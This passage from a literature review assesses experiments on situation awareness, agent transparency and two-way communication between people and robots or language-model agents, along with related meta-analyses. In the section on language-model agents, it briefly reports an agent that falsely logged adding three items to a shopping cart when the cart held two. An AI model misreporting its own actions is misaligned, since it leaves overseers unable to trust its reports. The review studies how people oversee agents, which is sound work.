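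The nuclear experiments are the most realistic of the four, so they deserve more weight than their size suggests when judging whether trained crews benefit from seeing what automation is doing. They are poorly suited to finding out which part of a display helps, because that requires many more comparisons than a few crews can provide. Researchers could use large groups of students to narrow the choice to two displays, then test those two with professionals in a full simulator, with one faulty recommendation among the good ones.

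## Experiments with two-way communication

In most of the display experiments, people could only accept or reject what the agent proposed. An operator with only those two answers cannot tell her drone about the farm track, so these experiments test at most half of Endsley's argument. In a smaller group of studies, people could also report facts, correct the agent or take over a decision from it.

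Writers on two-way communication often run three claims together, although each needs its own test:

- The agent's messages help the person. Researchers can test this by varying what the agent sends and measuring the person's SA or decisions.
- The person's messages help the agent. This requires varying whether the agent receives and uses those messages, then comparing its plans or the team's results.
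- The exchange makes their pictures converge. This requires a record of what both sides believe, before and after, about the matters that both need.

An experiment can allow two-way communication but test only one direction. For example, if every operator can report landing sites and the researchers vary only the drone's explanations, the results cannot show how much the operators' reports helped.

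### A robot that asked for corrections

In *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming*, Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues (2022) had 32 people aged 18 to 26 work with a simulated US Army robot. While the robot searched a building, the participant watched the road in front of it and reported armed people, large trucks and stopped vehicles.

Whenever somebody entered the area, the robot stated what kind of person it had detected and what that person was doing, and asked whether this was right. The participant could confirm or reject this assessment. If the participant rejected it, the robot offered three other descriptions, one of which was always correct.

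With the "directive" robot, the exchange ended there. The "nondirective" robot reviewed the answer and said whether it agreed. Each participant worked with one of the two robots, once in light traffic (something new about every ten seconds) and once in heavy traffic (every five seconds).

Wright and colleagues state that participants' corrections did not influence the simulation's outcome or change the participants' task. A participant could correct the robot by telling it that a man was armed, but the robot did not act on the correction. The study therefore cannot show whether people's messages help an agent. It also had no one-way condition, so it cannot show whether two-way communication is better than one-way. The researchers cite earlier work on that question.

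Traffic had a larger effect than the robot's style:

| Measure | Robot | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed people correctly identified | Directive | 93% | 86% |
| | Nondirective | 88% | 77% |
| Time to identify them | Directive | 4.2 s | 4.0 s |
| | Nondirective | 4.0 s | 6.0 s |
| False alarms about stopped vehicles | Directive | 8% | 37% |
| | Nondirective | 10% | 40% |

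False alarms rose about fourfold in heavy traffic whichever robot people had. For all 32 participants together, correct identifications of armed people fell from 90% to 81%. (The Army report gives these two figures as the directive group's, but they match the average of both groups.)

The clearest effect of style was the two-second delay in identifying armed people in heavy traffic. A plausible reason is that participants with the nondirective robot had to look back at the message window to read its reply. The finding is one of dozens of comparisons, though, and the groups had only 17 and 15 people. The researchers acknowledge that their tests of target identification had little power to detect differences, and they judged those results by the size of the difference instead of statistical significance.

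Wright and colleagues paused each session six times and each time asked eight SAGAT-style questions, three on perception, three on comprehension and two on projection. Neither style nor traffic made a difference to situation awareness at any level. Trust did not differ either, although the researchers had expected people to mind a robot that could contradict them.

They conclude that designers can give an agent the "final say" with little concern. The groups were too small to support that conclusion, and taking two seconds longer to notice a gunman might well matter to a soldier. The labels also suggest a broader difference than the experiment tested. "Directive" normally describes a dominant and precise way of speaking, but the robots differed mainly in whether they replied. Tone itself may matter. In a 2009 study by Rau and colleagues that the Army report describes, Chinese participants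 accepted more suggestions from a robot that spoke indirectly, while German participants accepted fewer.

### Silent, transparent, explainable and adaptive robots

*The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* describes a 2022 online experiment by Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman in which people's messages changed a robot's behaviour. Each of the 72 participants searched a simulated disaster site with the robot, a program called RescueBot. They had ten minutes to find eight victims and carry them to safety in a set order.

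Participants pressed buttons to report where they were searching, whom they had found and what they intended to do. RescueBot stored each report and acted on it. If a participant reported searching the area that RescueBot was about to enter, RescueBot went to the next closest area. If the participant had already found the victim RescueBot needed, it went to the area where the participant had found them.

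The researchers varied what RescueBot sent back, with 18 people for each style:

- The silent robot sent only requests for help.
- The transparent robot reported its findings, actions and decisions, such as which area it was moving to.
- The explainable robot added reasons, such as "because it is the closest unsearched area".
- The adaptive robot gave most reasons only once, and in the last five minutes sent only the most important messages.

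Everybody did the task twice. In one version, the person and the robot had four victims each and hardly needed each other. In the other they shared all eight, and the robot could not carry critically injured adults or tell girls from boys, so it had to ask for help. Twice in each task, the researchers paused the game for eight SAGAT questions about RescueBot. The average scores were:

| Robot | Separate work | Shared work |
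|---|---|---|
| Silent | 18% | 56% |
| Transparent | 42% | 59% |
| Adaptive | 44% | 69% |
| Explainable | 47% | 71% |

Most questions had five possible answers, and when the work was separate, people with the silent robot did about as well as if they had guessed. Each of the other communication styles more than doubled the score. This is good evidence that an agent's messages help the person, because the researchers varied the robot's messages but kept its other rules the same.

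The evidence that reasons add something is weaker. When the work was shared, only the explainable robot's score was significantly higher than the silent robot's. But the adaptive robot's score was two points below the explainable robot's, and with groups of 18, a difference that small can determine which result is significant. The explainable and transparent robots' scores did not differ significantly in either version.

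Nearly all the questions were about perception, such as where RescueBot was and whom it had found. One was about what RescueBot would do next, but it was used only when the work was separate. None were about the reasons for RescueBot's actions, although the explanations were about those reasons.

Verhagen and colleagues suggest that SA was higher in the shared version because people who depend on a robot pay more attention to it. They may be right, but three of the eight questions also changed. Two of the new questions asked which victims RescueBot could not carry or identify, which even the silent robot revealed whenever it asked for help. Three questions make up 37.5 percentage points of the score, so the change in questions could account for nearly all of the silent robot's 38-point rise.

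Better SA did not measurably improve the rescue. The four styles did not differ significantly in team performance or workload. When RescueBot gave reasons, people left it to collect more of the victims they had found. Verhagen and colleagues review an earlier study of a similar search task by Li, Sun and Miller, in which an agent that shared only its goals was more effective than one that also shared its knowledge of the surroundings.

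### What the participants' messages were worth

Participants who sent RescueBot more messages belonged to more successful teams. Each extra message was associated with a team score 0.7 percentage points higher in the shared version and 0.3 points higher in the separate version. This difference is what one would expect if the messages were helping the robot.

However, participants sent messages by pressing a button after they searched an area or found a victim. Someone who played faster had more to report and probably rescued more victims, so the number of messages may partly reflect how much work people had done. The analysis also treats two games by the same person as if different people had played them, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

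All participants had the same buttons, and RescueBot used every report. The researchers would have needed another group, whose robot did not receive the reports, to measure how much the reports helped. If teams in that group searched more areas twice and rescued fewer victims, the difference would be a direct measure of the reports' benefit.

When RescueBot communicated, people sent more messages if the work was shared than if it was separate. When it was silent, they sent about the same number in both versions, perhaps because they saw no sign that anybody was listening. A designer who needs reports from an operator may therefore have to make the agent acknowledge them, although acknowledgements can take extra time, as they did with the Army's nondirective robot.

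### Deciding who decides

*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, a Delft doctoral thesis (Verhagen, 2026), reports two later experiments. The earlier one again used RescueBot, which stored what people told it about the search and avoided areas they had covered. This time its messages were the same for everyone, and the four groups of 20 differed in how closely they worked with it, from doing everything separately to having to clear every obstacle and carry every victim together.

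The robot also gave three scripted warnings of approaching rain, the second of which was wrong. Trust fell after the mistake in every group. In the two groups that could or had to act jointly with the robot, trust did not return to its original level, and ratings followed the robot's accuracy more closely. Verhagen takes this as early evidence that joint work helps people calibrate their trust.

The averages suggest a more modest conclusion. On a five-point scale, people who had to do everything jointly fell from 4.14 to 3.01 and then rose to 3.73, while those who worked separately fell from 3.91 to 3.24 and then rose to 3.69. The two groups ended with almost the same score, and the first had started higher and fallen further. The groups did not differ in how often they followed good advice and ignored bad advice. The experiment did not measure SA.

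In the later experiment, people could overrule an agent about who should make a decision. Another 72 participants worked with two simulated firefighting robots on choices such as whether to send firefighters into a dangerous building. Each robot estimated how morally sensitive a decision was, from 0 to 6, and passed the decision to the participant if the estimate was above a limit, which was 3.5 for the more cautious robot and 5 for the more independent one. The participant could take over any decision the robot had kept, or hand a decision to the robot.

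Taking back a decision changed the robot's behaviour at once, but not its later judgement. The robot calculated sensitivity from facts such as the temperature and the number of victims, using formulas that the researchers had fitted to a survey beforehand. A participant who took back the same kind of decision three times would still have to do so a fourth time.

One group received the robot's estimate and a description of the situation. Another also saw how much each fact had contributed to the estimate, and a third saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option. People who saw the consequences took back more decisions. Seeing each fact's contribution had no such effect, perhaps because it explained the robot's arithmetic but not what was at stake. The content of an agent's message can therefore change how often people step in, which is useful to know when choosing what to disclose.

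It is less clear whether participants stepped in at the right times. The survey had suggested that people become uncomfortable with letting a robot decide once sensitivity passes about 4.2. The more independent robot kept decisions with a sensitivity of up to 5, and participants took back only about 27% of those between 4.2 and 5.

One robot passed 71% of decisions to the participant and the other only 19%. The robots announced every allocation, yet only 53% of participants could say afterwards that the robots differed in this way. A summary such as "I have made eight of the last ten decisions" might have helped participants see the pattern more than another explanation of a single decision.

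Verhagen asked SAGAT questions at all three levels in this experiment, about the fire as well as the robot. The answers went into an overall score for human control, which is the lowest of several measures. The explanations did not significantly change that score, but we cannot tell from the score whether the explanations improved comprehension or projection.

The thesis also describes a real firefighting robot that proposes where to go next, explains why and drives there by itself. Experts watched video to compare it with ordinary remote control. Their opinions can guide its design, but they do not show what an operator and the robot would know about each other in a fire.

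The 2025 experiment by Vogl and colleagues with Army aviators also had a two-way element, but the same panel let people see the program's workload estimate and influence its choices. The results therefore cannot separate the value of seeing the estimate from the value of being able to respond.

### A synthetic pilot in a drone crew

Nancy Cooke's group ran the experiments in which an agent depended most on its human teammates. In *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018), McNeese, Demir, Cooke and Myers had crews of three fly a simulated drone and photograph targets. The navigator knew the route and its restrictions, the pilot controlled speed and altitude, and the photographer set the camera. They communicated by text.

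The navigator, pilot and photographer had to exchange information to get a good photograph. The navigator told the pilot about the next target, the pilot and photographer agreed on a speed and altitude that suited the camera, and the photographer reported when the picture was good so that the pilot could move on. Here a person's message changed what the agent did, because the pilot did not know where to fly without the navigator's information.

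There were three kinds of pilot, with ten crews for each. One was a program built on ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking, and another was an ordinary participant. The third was a trained experimenter, who followed a script for passing on and requesting information at the right moments. Crews with the program did about as well on the overall mission as crews with an ordinary participant, but dealt with each target less efficiently. Crews with the experimenter did best.

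In *Team Situation Awareness Within the Context of Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2017), Demir, McNeese and Cooke examined who offered information unprompted (pushing) and who had to ask for it (pulling). Teams that included an autonomous program did less of both than all-human teams. Pushing was associated with better team situation awareness and better performance. The program was poor at anticipating what its teammates would need, so they had to ask or wait.

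This result is consistent with the argument for sending forecasts of trouble early, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of communication. Replacing the pilot changed flying skill, command of language and timing, as well as how readily the pilot volunteered information. The trained experimenter also knew the task far better than a participant who had just learned it. Researchers could separate these effects by keeping the same program and changing only when it sends information.

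Team SA in these studies also differs from SAGAT scores. The researchers judged it by how crews coped with unexpected events during the mission. Unlike a questionnaire, this method captures whether information reached the person who needed it in time, but it does not distinguish perception, comprehension and projection. It is also close to a measure of performance, so a link between team SA and performance is less surprising than it would be with SAGAT.

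In some experiments in this programme, a person stood in for the synthetic pilot. In one, the pilot was another participant whom the rest of the crew believed to be a computer. In later work on failures, a hidden experimenter played the agent. Such studies can show how people treat what they believe is a machine, and they let researchers test abilities that software does not yet have. They cannot show that a program would interpret an unexpected message correctly or respond to it appropriately.

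Verhagen and colleagues found that extra messages went with better results in their rescue task. This surprised them, because a 2016 report by Cooke, Demir and McNeese had linked more team messages to worse performance. The two findings may be compatible, since counting messages does not separate useful reports from repeated requests. A button press that reports a victim's location gives the robot information it can use, while a crew that exchanges many messages may be asking for the same information again and again.

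People may also fail to ask questions when they should. In a 2003 study by Fong, Thorpe and Baur, described in the US Army report, people guided a robot through a congested area, and they and the robot could ask each other questions. Most people answered the robot's questions, but nobody asked the robot any. They thought they could judge its state from how it was performing, and some had mistaken ideas of how it worked.

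### Whether the two pictures converge

None of these experiments measured what the agent believed and compared it with what the person believed:

| Experiment | What controlled the agent | Did people's messages change its behaviour? | SA measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | A script | No | The person's, at all three levels |
| Verhagen and colleagues, rescue | Fixed rules | Yes | The person's, mostly perception |
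| Verhagen, rain warnings | Fixed rules and a script | Yes, in the search | None |
| Verhagen, firefighting | Fixed rules | Yes, in who decided | The person's, at all three levels, within one overall score |
| McNeese and colleagues | A program, a participant or an experimenter | Yes | The crew's, from how it handled problems |

The claim that an agent's messages help the person has the best support, though in these two-way studies mainly at Level 1. The claim that people's messages help the agent rests on a correlation in the rescue task and on the obvious fact that a pilot needs a route. Wright and colleagues also cite research in which robots performed better when they could get information from people, including *Designing Robot Learners That Ask Good Questions*. None of these experiments removed the person's messages to test how much worse the team would do without them.

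People could also send a narrower range of messages than Endsley's argument calls for. RescueBot's partners could report what they had found (Level 1) and where they intended to go (Level 3), but had no button for giving a reason. Participants could tell the Army's robot that it had misinterpreted somebody's behaviour, which is a Level 2 correction, but the robot did not use the answer.

Measuring the person's SA alone cannot establish convergence, and neither can scoring the person and the system separately. Suppose a drone's operator and its software need the same ten facts, and each has seven right. They may have all seven in common, or as few as four (7 + 7 − 10). After an exchange, each has eight right, with six to eight in common. The number in common could have risen from four to eight or fallen from seven to six, even though both scores improved.

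Researchers therefore have to compare the answers item by item. They also have to check them against the truth, because both sides can give the same wrong answer.

The agent's side of this comparison is easy to record because RescueBot already kept a list of the areas searched and the victims found. At each pause, the researchers could have asked the person which areas the team had searched and compared the answer with both that list and what really happened. For Level 3, they could have asked the person where RescueBot would go next, and had RescueBot's program predict where the person would go.

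One experiment with four groups could test all three claims. RescueBot would give its reasons to two groups and stay silent with the other two. In each pair, only one group would have buttons for sending reports to the robot. The effect of the reasons on people's answers would show whether the agent's messages help the person, and the effect of the buttons on repeated searches would show whether people's messages help the agent. The item-by-item comparison would show whether the person's and the agent's understanding of the situation had become more alike.

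## Systematic reviews and meta-analyses

Endsley's case for fuller messages holds only if what an agent discloses improves the person's SA and better SA improves their work. Most single experiments are too small to settle either point, so reviewers have combined them. Some describe each study's result in words, while others do a meta-analysis, which converts the results to a common scale and averages them.

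### Whether transparency improves situation awareness

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a report for Australia's defence research agency, found only five studies that had varied an agent's transparency. All were military-themed simulations. Only one, an experiment with the US Army's squad robot, had measured SA, and in it fuller displays helped up to a point. Across the five studies, people generally performed better when they saw an agent's reasoning, but in two of them further information worsened performance.

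*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reports a later, wider search. The review accepted peer-reviewed experiments in English, published between January 2000 and January 2021, that compared degrees of transparency in a safety-critical task and measured SA, workload or performance. Of 1,575 papers, 17 qualified. Twelve of these used students or other people without experience of the job, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 participants.

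Nine of the 17 studies measured SA. Transparency improved it in some, made no detectable difference in others, and did not worsen it in any. Sometimes a single study had both results. In an experiment on planning joint missions for helicopters and drones, for example, transparency raised SAGAT scores but not SART self-ratings.

The participants' task seemed to matter. In six studies they judged an agent's proposals, in five they supervised the agent and stepped in when necessary, and in six they only watched. Van de Merwe and colleagues consider the evidence for SA and performance promising for the first two tasks. Workload rose in only two of the studies that measured it.

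The review did not calculate an average effect. Its table has an arrow for each result and counts any result that fell short of statistical significance as "no effect", which can hide real benefits. An experiment with two groups of 20 has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit (half a standard deviation), so most such experiments would find no significant effect even if every display produced a benefit of that size. On the other hand, the review left out technical reports and other work without peer review, where disappointing results often end up. A mixture of improvements and null results is consistent with a modest real benefit, but selective publication could also produce it.

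### Whether transparency improves performance

The largest review is *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023). Other researchers cite it, together with the narrative reviews, as evidence that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without requiring more time or effort. In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Rajabiyazdi (2023) counts 81 studies in the meta-analysis but describes its statistical claims as partial and notes that it does not specify its basis for comparing the studies.

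Rajabiyazdi's own meta-analysis, part of a doctorate at the University of Toronto under Greg Jamieson, was stricter about comparability. An experiment qualified if it met five conditions:

1. It assigned people to conditions at random.
2. The situation involved uncertainty and vulnerability.
3. The transparent display disclosed information about the automation.
4. The experiment allowed at least one of three comparisons, in which the fuller display added one type of information, two types, or more than two.
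5. It measured performance, reliance, trust, workload or SA.

Forty-six experiments qualified for the review. Of these, 30 measured task performance and 12 measured situation awareness (SA). *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, a 2023 talk by Rajabiyazdi, describes one of the resulting analyses, which pooled ten comparable studies and did not establish that transparency improves task performance on average. At the time of the talk, the 12 SA studies had not yet been meta-analysed, and neither publication bias nor study quality had been checked.

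In a talk hosted by TorCHI, the Toronto human-computer interaction group, Rajabiyazdi concluded that there is little evidence for transparency as a principle that designers can apply everywhere. TorCHI adds in its summary that different ways of applying the principle have produced contradictory results, even in similar settings.

A meta-analysis that fails to show a benefit has not necessarily shown that there is none. In an invented example, ten experiments, each with two groups of 20 people, find an average benefit of 0.25 standard deviations, and the true benefit varies between experiments with a standard deviation of 0.35. The 95% confidence interval for the average then runs from −0.04 to 0.54. This includes both zero and a medium-sized benefit, so researchers could not conclude that transparency helps on average, or that its effect is negligible. To show that the effect is negligible,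 they would need a narrow interval around zero. Even if every display had the same effect, they would need about 40 experiments of this size to narrow the interval to 0.1 on either side of the average.

A designer with a new system needs the prediction interval instead, which estimates the range of effects in the next comparable case. In the invented example it runs from −0.50 to 1.00, so the new display might help a great deal or do real harm. More experiments of the same kind would not narrow this range much. To narrow it, researchers would have to find out why the effects differ.

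### Why results differ between experiments

One reason is that researchers use "transparency" to mean different things. In three of Bhaskara's five studies, the display classed as highly transparent added forecasts. In another it added uncertainty, and in the RoboLeader experiments it added the age of a report. An average across these studies would not describe any one of them. Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson had found the same problem in a 2020 review of transparency models.

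The agent's reliability can also reverse a result. Suppose that reasons raise people's acceptance of right advice from 80% to 95%, and of wrong advice from 40% to 70%. Suppose also that people choose correctly when they reject wrong advice, but not when they reject right advice.

| Share of the agent's advice that is right | Correct decisions without reasons | Correct decisions with reasons |
|---|---|---|
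| 90% | 78% | 88.5% |
| 67% | 73% | 73% |
| 50% | 70% | 62.5% |

The reasons affect people in the same way in every row, but they help when the agent is good and do harm when it is poor. At 67% reliability, the benefit and the harm cancel out. A meta-analysis that ignores reliability could average benefits in some studies with harms in others and find no overall effect.

A review's conclusions also depend on which outcome it measures. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) reports an experiment in which greater transparency did not make decisions more accurate, but people checked the automation less and no longer slowed down when the risk was high. A reviewer would record no effect if the outcome were accuracy and a benefit if it were time, although less checking is a benefit only if the checks were unnecessary.

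### Whether people with better SA perform better

In her 2021 review of SAGAT and SPAM, Endsley also examined whether SA scores predict performance. She reported that they did in 89% of studies, with an average correlation of 0.46. The review covered 243 studies, but only 46 papers contributed to this part.

Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, objected to how Endsley reached these figures. She gave a paper the full score if at least one of its correlations between SA and performance was significant, however many others were not. She then averaged only the correlations that were significant or nearly so.

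They reanalysed 38 of the 46 papers, using all 241 correlations that the papers reported in detail. Of these, 124 were not significant by Endsley's test. With all 241 included, the average correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.29.

The rule of at least one significant result is easy to satisfy. Half the papers had 24 participants or fewer, and the typical paper reported three correlations for each measure of SA. If the true correlation is 0.29, a single test with 24 people has a 41% chance of reaching significance. The chance that at least one of three does so is

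1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 0.79

So nearly four in five papers would get full marks. About one in seven would even if SA had nothing to do with performance (1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14). These figures assume the three tests are independent. Tests on the same people are usually correlated, so the real chances are somewhat lower.

Averaging only significant results also sets a minimum for the average. With 24 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant in the one-tailed test Endsley used, or about 0.27 to count as nearly significant, and weaker correlations are left out of the average.

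The figure of 0.29 may be too high, because Bakdash and colleagues found another 139 correlations, in 14 of the papers, that the researchers had evidently tested but either left out or described only as not significant.

Bakdash (2021) and five co-authors then published a full meta-analysis based on a systematic search instead of Endsley's list. It covered 678 effects from 77 papers and ten measures of SA. The average correlation was 0.26, and individual effects could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. They concluded that SA measures predict performance only weakly on average, and that a design that improves SA may not meaningfully improve performance. The moderate link reported in *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* comes from 265 effects in studies from 2000 to 2024. Of the seven factors that might influence SA in those studies, task type had the strongest association with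 it.

If the scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.26 means that, of two drone operators picked at random, the one with the higher SA score will also fly the better mission about 58% of the time. With a correlation of 0.46, this rises to about 65%, compared with 50% by chance.

*Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025), a defence of the field, rejects this criticism of SA. It argues that Bakdash's analysis ignored how particular aspects of SA logically relate to particular aspects of performance, and it cites Endsley's 0.46 as the better evidence. Endsley had similarly justified selecting results on the grounds that not all SA is relevant to every measure of performance.

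Averaging correlations between situation awareness and performance can dilute the relevant ones with irrelevant ones. An operator who knows her drone's rate of battery use should make better decisions about diverting it, but she need not answer the radio any faster. Researchers have to choose the relevant pairs of measures before they see the results, though. If they take significance as the sign that a pair was relevant, no data could count against the theory, which is the circular reasoning Flach warned about.

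Measurement error also weakens correlations. If the SA questionnaire had a reliability of 0.6 and the performance score 0.8 (again invented figures), an observed correlation of 0.26 would correspond to a true one of about 0.38 (0.26 ÷ √(0.6 × 0.8)). The correlation may therefore be stronger than the overall average when the facts tested match the decisions scored and both are measured well. Until a meta-analysis pools such cases by a rule set in advance, 0.26 to 0.29 is a better working estimate than 0.46.

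### What the two steps add up to

These figures help explain why transparency could improve SA without any visible improvement in performance. Suppose a new display raises SA by half a standard deviation, which would be a good result. Suppose also that SA is the only route by which the display affects the work, and that the whole correlation between SA and performance is causal. The expected gain in performance is then

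0.5 × 0.26 = 0.13 standard deviations

An experiment would need more than 900 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that small. With Endsley's correlation of 0.46, the gain would be 0.23, and the experiment would still need about 300 people in each group. The largest of the 17 studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed had 176 participants in total.

Skilled people probably have better SA and also perform better for other reasons, such as faster reactions, so treating the correlation as causal is likely to overstate the effect of SA. The assumption that a display can improve performance only by raising SA is too strict. A display may help by supplying one fact at the moment of decision, without much change in the person's overall SA score, as RoboLeader's reasons apparently did. Experimenters who want to know whether a message improves decisions therefore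 have to measure the decisions, because a rise in SA predicts them too weakly.

### How much of the work the agent takes over

A person's SA can be affected by what an agent does as well as by what it discloses. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) starts from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. The degree was higher if the automation had more authority within a stage of the work or took over later stages, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the information.

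Because few of the experiments reported effect sizes, the 2014 analysis used rankings. Within each experiment, it ranked the systems by degree of automation and by people's results, with a tie where the difference was not significant. It then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the two rankings match perfectly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
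|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and the person took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with worse recovery from failures and lower situation awareness. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect because a taller tree has further to fall.

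The evidence on SA is the weakest. Five experiments found lower SA with more automation, four found no difference and two found higher SA, and the average effect was barely significant in a one-tailed test. The analysis also defined SA broadly, counting performance errors such as following wrong advice as lost SA, alongside SAGAT scores and self-ratings. It therefore cannot show that lost SA caused those errors.

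The trade-off was steeper when the automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. In the six experiments that included this change, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery, though at most three of the six measured recovery. This result agrees with the flight-planning experiments and is another reason for an agent to send its facts and forecasts before its recommendation.

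The 2014 analysis tested whether the trade-off was smaller in experiments with clear displays of the automation's state, as it should be if transparency protects people from the lumberjack effect. It found no such difference, but with so few experiments it had little chance of finding one. Researchers also dispute whether the effect occurs in complex workplaces. In 2019 Jamieson and Skraaning published results from a process-control simulation that they believed contradicted it. According to a later reply, weaknesses in the simulation and its measures limit what those results can show.

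Johnson's own synthesis covers 35 studies of adaptive automation, which does more or less of the task as conditions change. Compared with fixed automation or manual control, adaptive automation improved task performance by about 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.60). Measures of safety, which included SA and recovery from failures, improved by about 0.30 (0.05 to 0.55), and workload fell by about 0.50 (0.25 to 0.75). The figures are probably rough, because all three intervals have the same width, which would be surprising for outcomes measured in different sets of studies.

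These results support Endsley's idea of flexible autonomy more than her argument about messages. Johnson reports that adaptive systems tended to work better when they showed their current mode and why they had switched to it. But the pooled figures compare adaptive systems with other kinds of control, so they do not measure how much that information contributed.

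## Studies of agents built on language models

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the agent's messages in advance or gave it fixed rules for choosing them. An agent built on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, writes its own messages. Programmers use such agents to build whole software features, and other people use them to search websites or fill a shopping cart. An agent can work on one request for minutes or hours, often while the person does something else.

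The person can write freely too. RescueBot's partners had no button for giving a reason, but a programmer can give a coding agent both an instruction and the reason for it, such as to hide authors' names from reviewers because everyone in the field knows everyone else. In practice, people leave a lot unsaid. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), Tang and colleagues analysed 11,579 sessions with two coding assistants and found that developers rarely specified a task at the start and refined their requests as they went along. Until they do, the agent has to fill the gaps itself, and the person may not know that there was anything to decide.

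### What these agents display

*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) sorts an agent's messages by Endsley's levels, with its goals at Level 2, where Sanneman and Shah also put them. For an agent that is changing who can see what on a conference's website, the levels might look like this:

| Level | What the agent displays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Action logs and progress | "Changed three files. All 12 checks pass." |
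| 2 | Goals, constraints, reasons and assumptions | "Hid reviewers' names from authors, assuming that reviews are anonymous." |
| 3 | Planned steps, expected results, risks and confidence | "Next I will restrict downloads. Old links may stop working. 90% confident." |

Information for Level 1, perception, is the easiest to produce, and there is usually too much of it. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. Ten often watched the agent work, hoping to catch mistakes, but they mostly found its running log illegible, though one of them stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder.

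*Project Progress Desk* (2026) reduces the log to a progress bar for each project. Agents report results in short receipts, which the program compares with the project's checklist. In its example, a receipt for 23 of 30 planned runs moves a project from 58.4% to 64.4% complete. The bars show someone with 30 projects which one is stuck, but not whether the 23 runs used the right settings.

Even Level 1 messages can be false when an agent writes them. In a study from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote in its log that it had put three items in a shopping cart. The cart held only two, but the participant believed the log.

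### When the checks pass and the code is wrong

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch a coding agent's mistakes. Each of 36 participants did six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and wrong in four. In two of those four, the code failed the automatic checks, with a comment that exposed the problem. In the other two, it passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

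Participants readily dealt with the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They correctly read that "all checks pass" (Level 1 in Endsley's terms) but wrongly concluded that the code met the requirements (Level 2).

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

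A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Handing work to an agent also affects what people know about the result. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. One group had an agent that edited the code directly, showed each change for approval and summarised what it had done. The other had a chatbot that gave only short, generic code snippets, so the students wrote most of the code themselves. Both tools used the same language model.

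The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they later scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. When they then had to extend the program without the agent, they did little better than the others, although they had started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the chatbot did better on the extension.

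The agent group did worse on three of the four types of question. The exception was questions about how the page would behave if a given piece of code changed, which is the type closest to projection. These worse results are the out-of-the-loop problem in a new setting. The displayed changes and summaries did not prevent it, though they may have helped a little, since the experiment did not vary them. Some of the questions also went beyond what an overseer needs to know, such as which of two equivalent snippets was in the code.

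### Plans and questions before the work begins

An agent can show its plan before acting and let the person edit it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) found that people's edits could repair flawed plans but could also damage good ones. Taking part in planning and execution did not significantly improve the calibration of participants' trust, and they tended to trust the agent regardless of what they were allowed to change.

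Decisions are hard to find in a long plan. Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, built a tool that asks the programmer about them one at a time. For a conference website, it might ask whether to hide reviewers' identities from authors, with an argument for each answer. The programmer clicks yes or no and can add a comment. Each answer goes into a list that the programmer can edit, and the tool writes tests to check that the finished code matches it.

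Fourteen programmers did one 25-minute task with Aporia and another with Claude Code, a standard coding agent that used the same language model. They then described from memory what their programs did. With Aporia, 4.7% of the rules they described contradicted the code, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. For example, one participant wrote that people unconnected with a paper could see nothing, but the program let them open the paper. Participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia and did not report a higher workload.

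This comes close to the item-by-item comparison that the two-way experiments lacked, because it compares a person's beliefs with what the agent built. It does not isolate the effect of the questions, since Aporia also supplied the list and the tests. (Participants liked the list much more than the tests.)

Questions can have the opposite effect on checking. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to make three everyday decisions with fixed requirements, such as choosing a smart lock. For half the participants, a chat assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of the assistant's three answers each broke one requirement, for example by proposing installation in two weeks when the deadline was one.

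| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the answer | 81 s | 55 s |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

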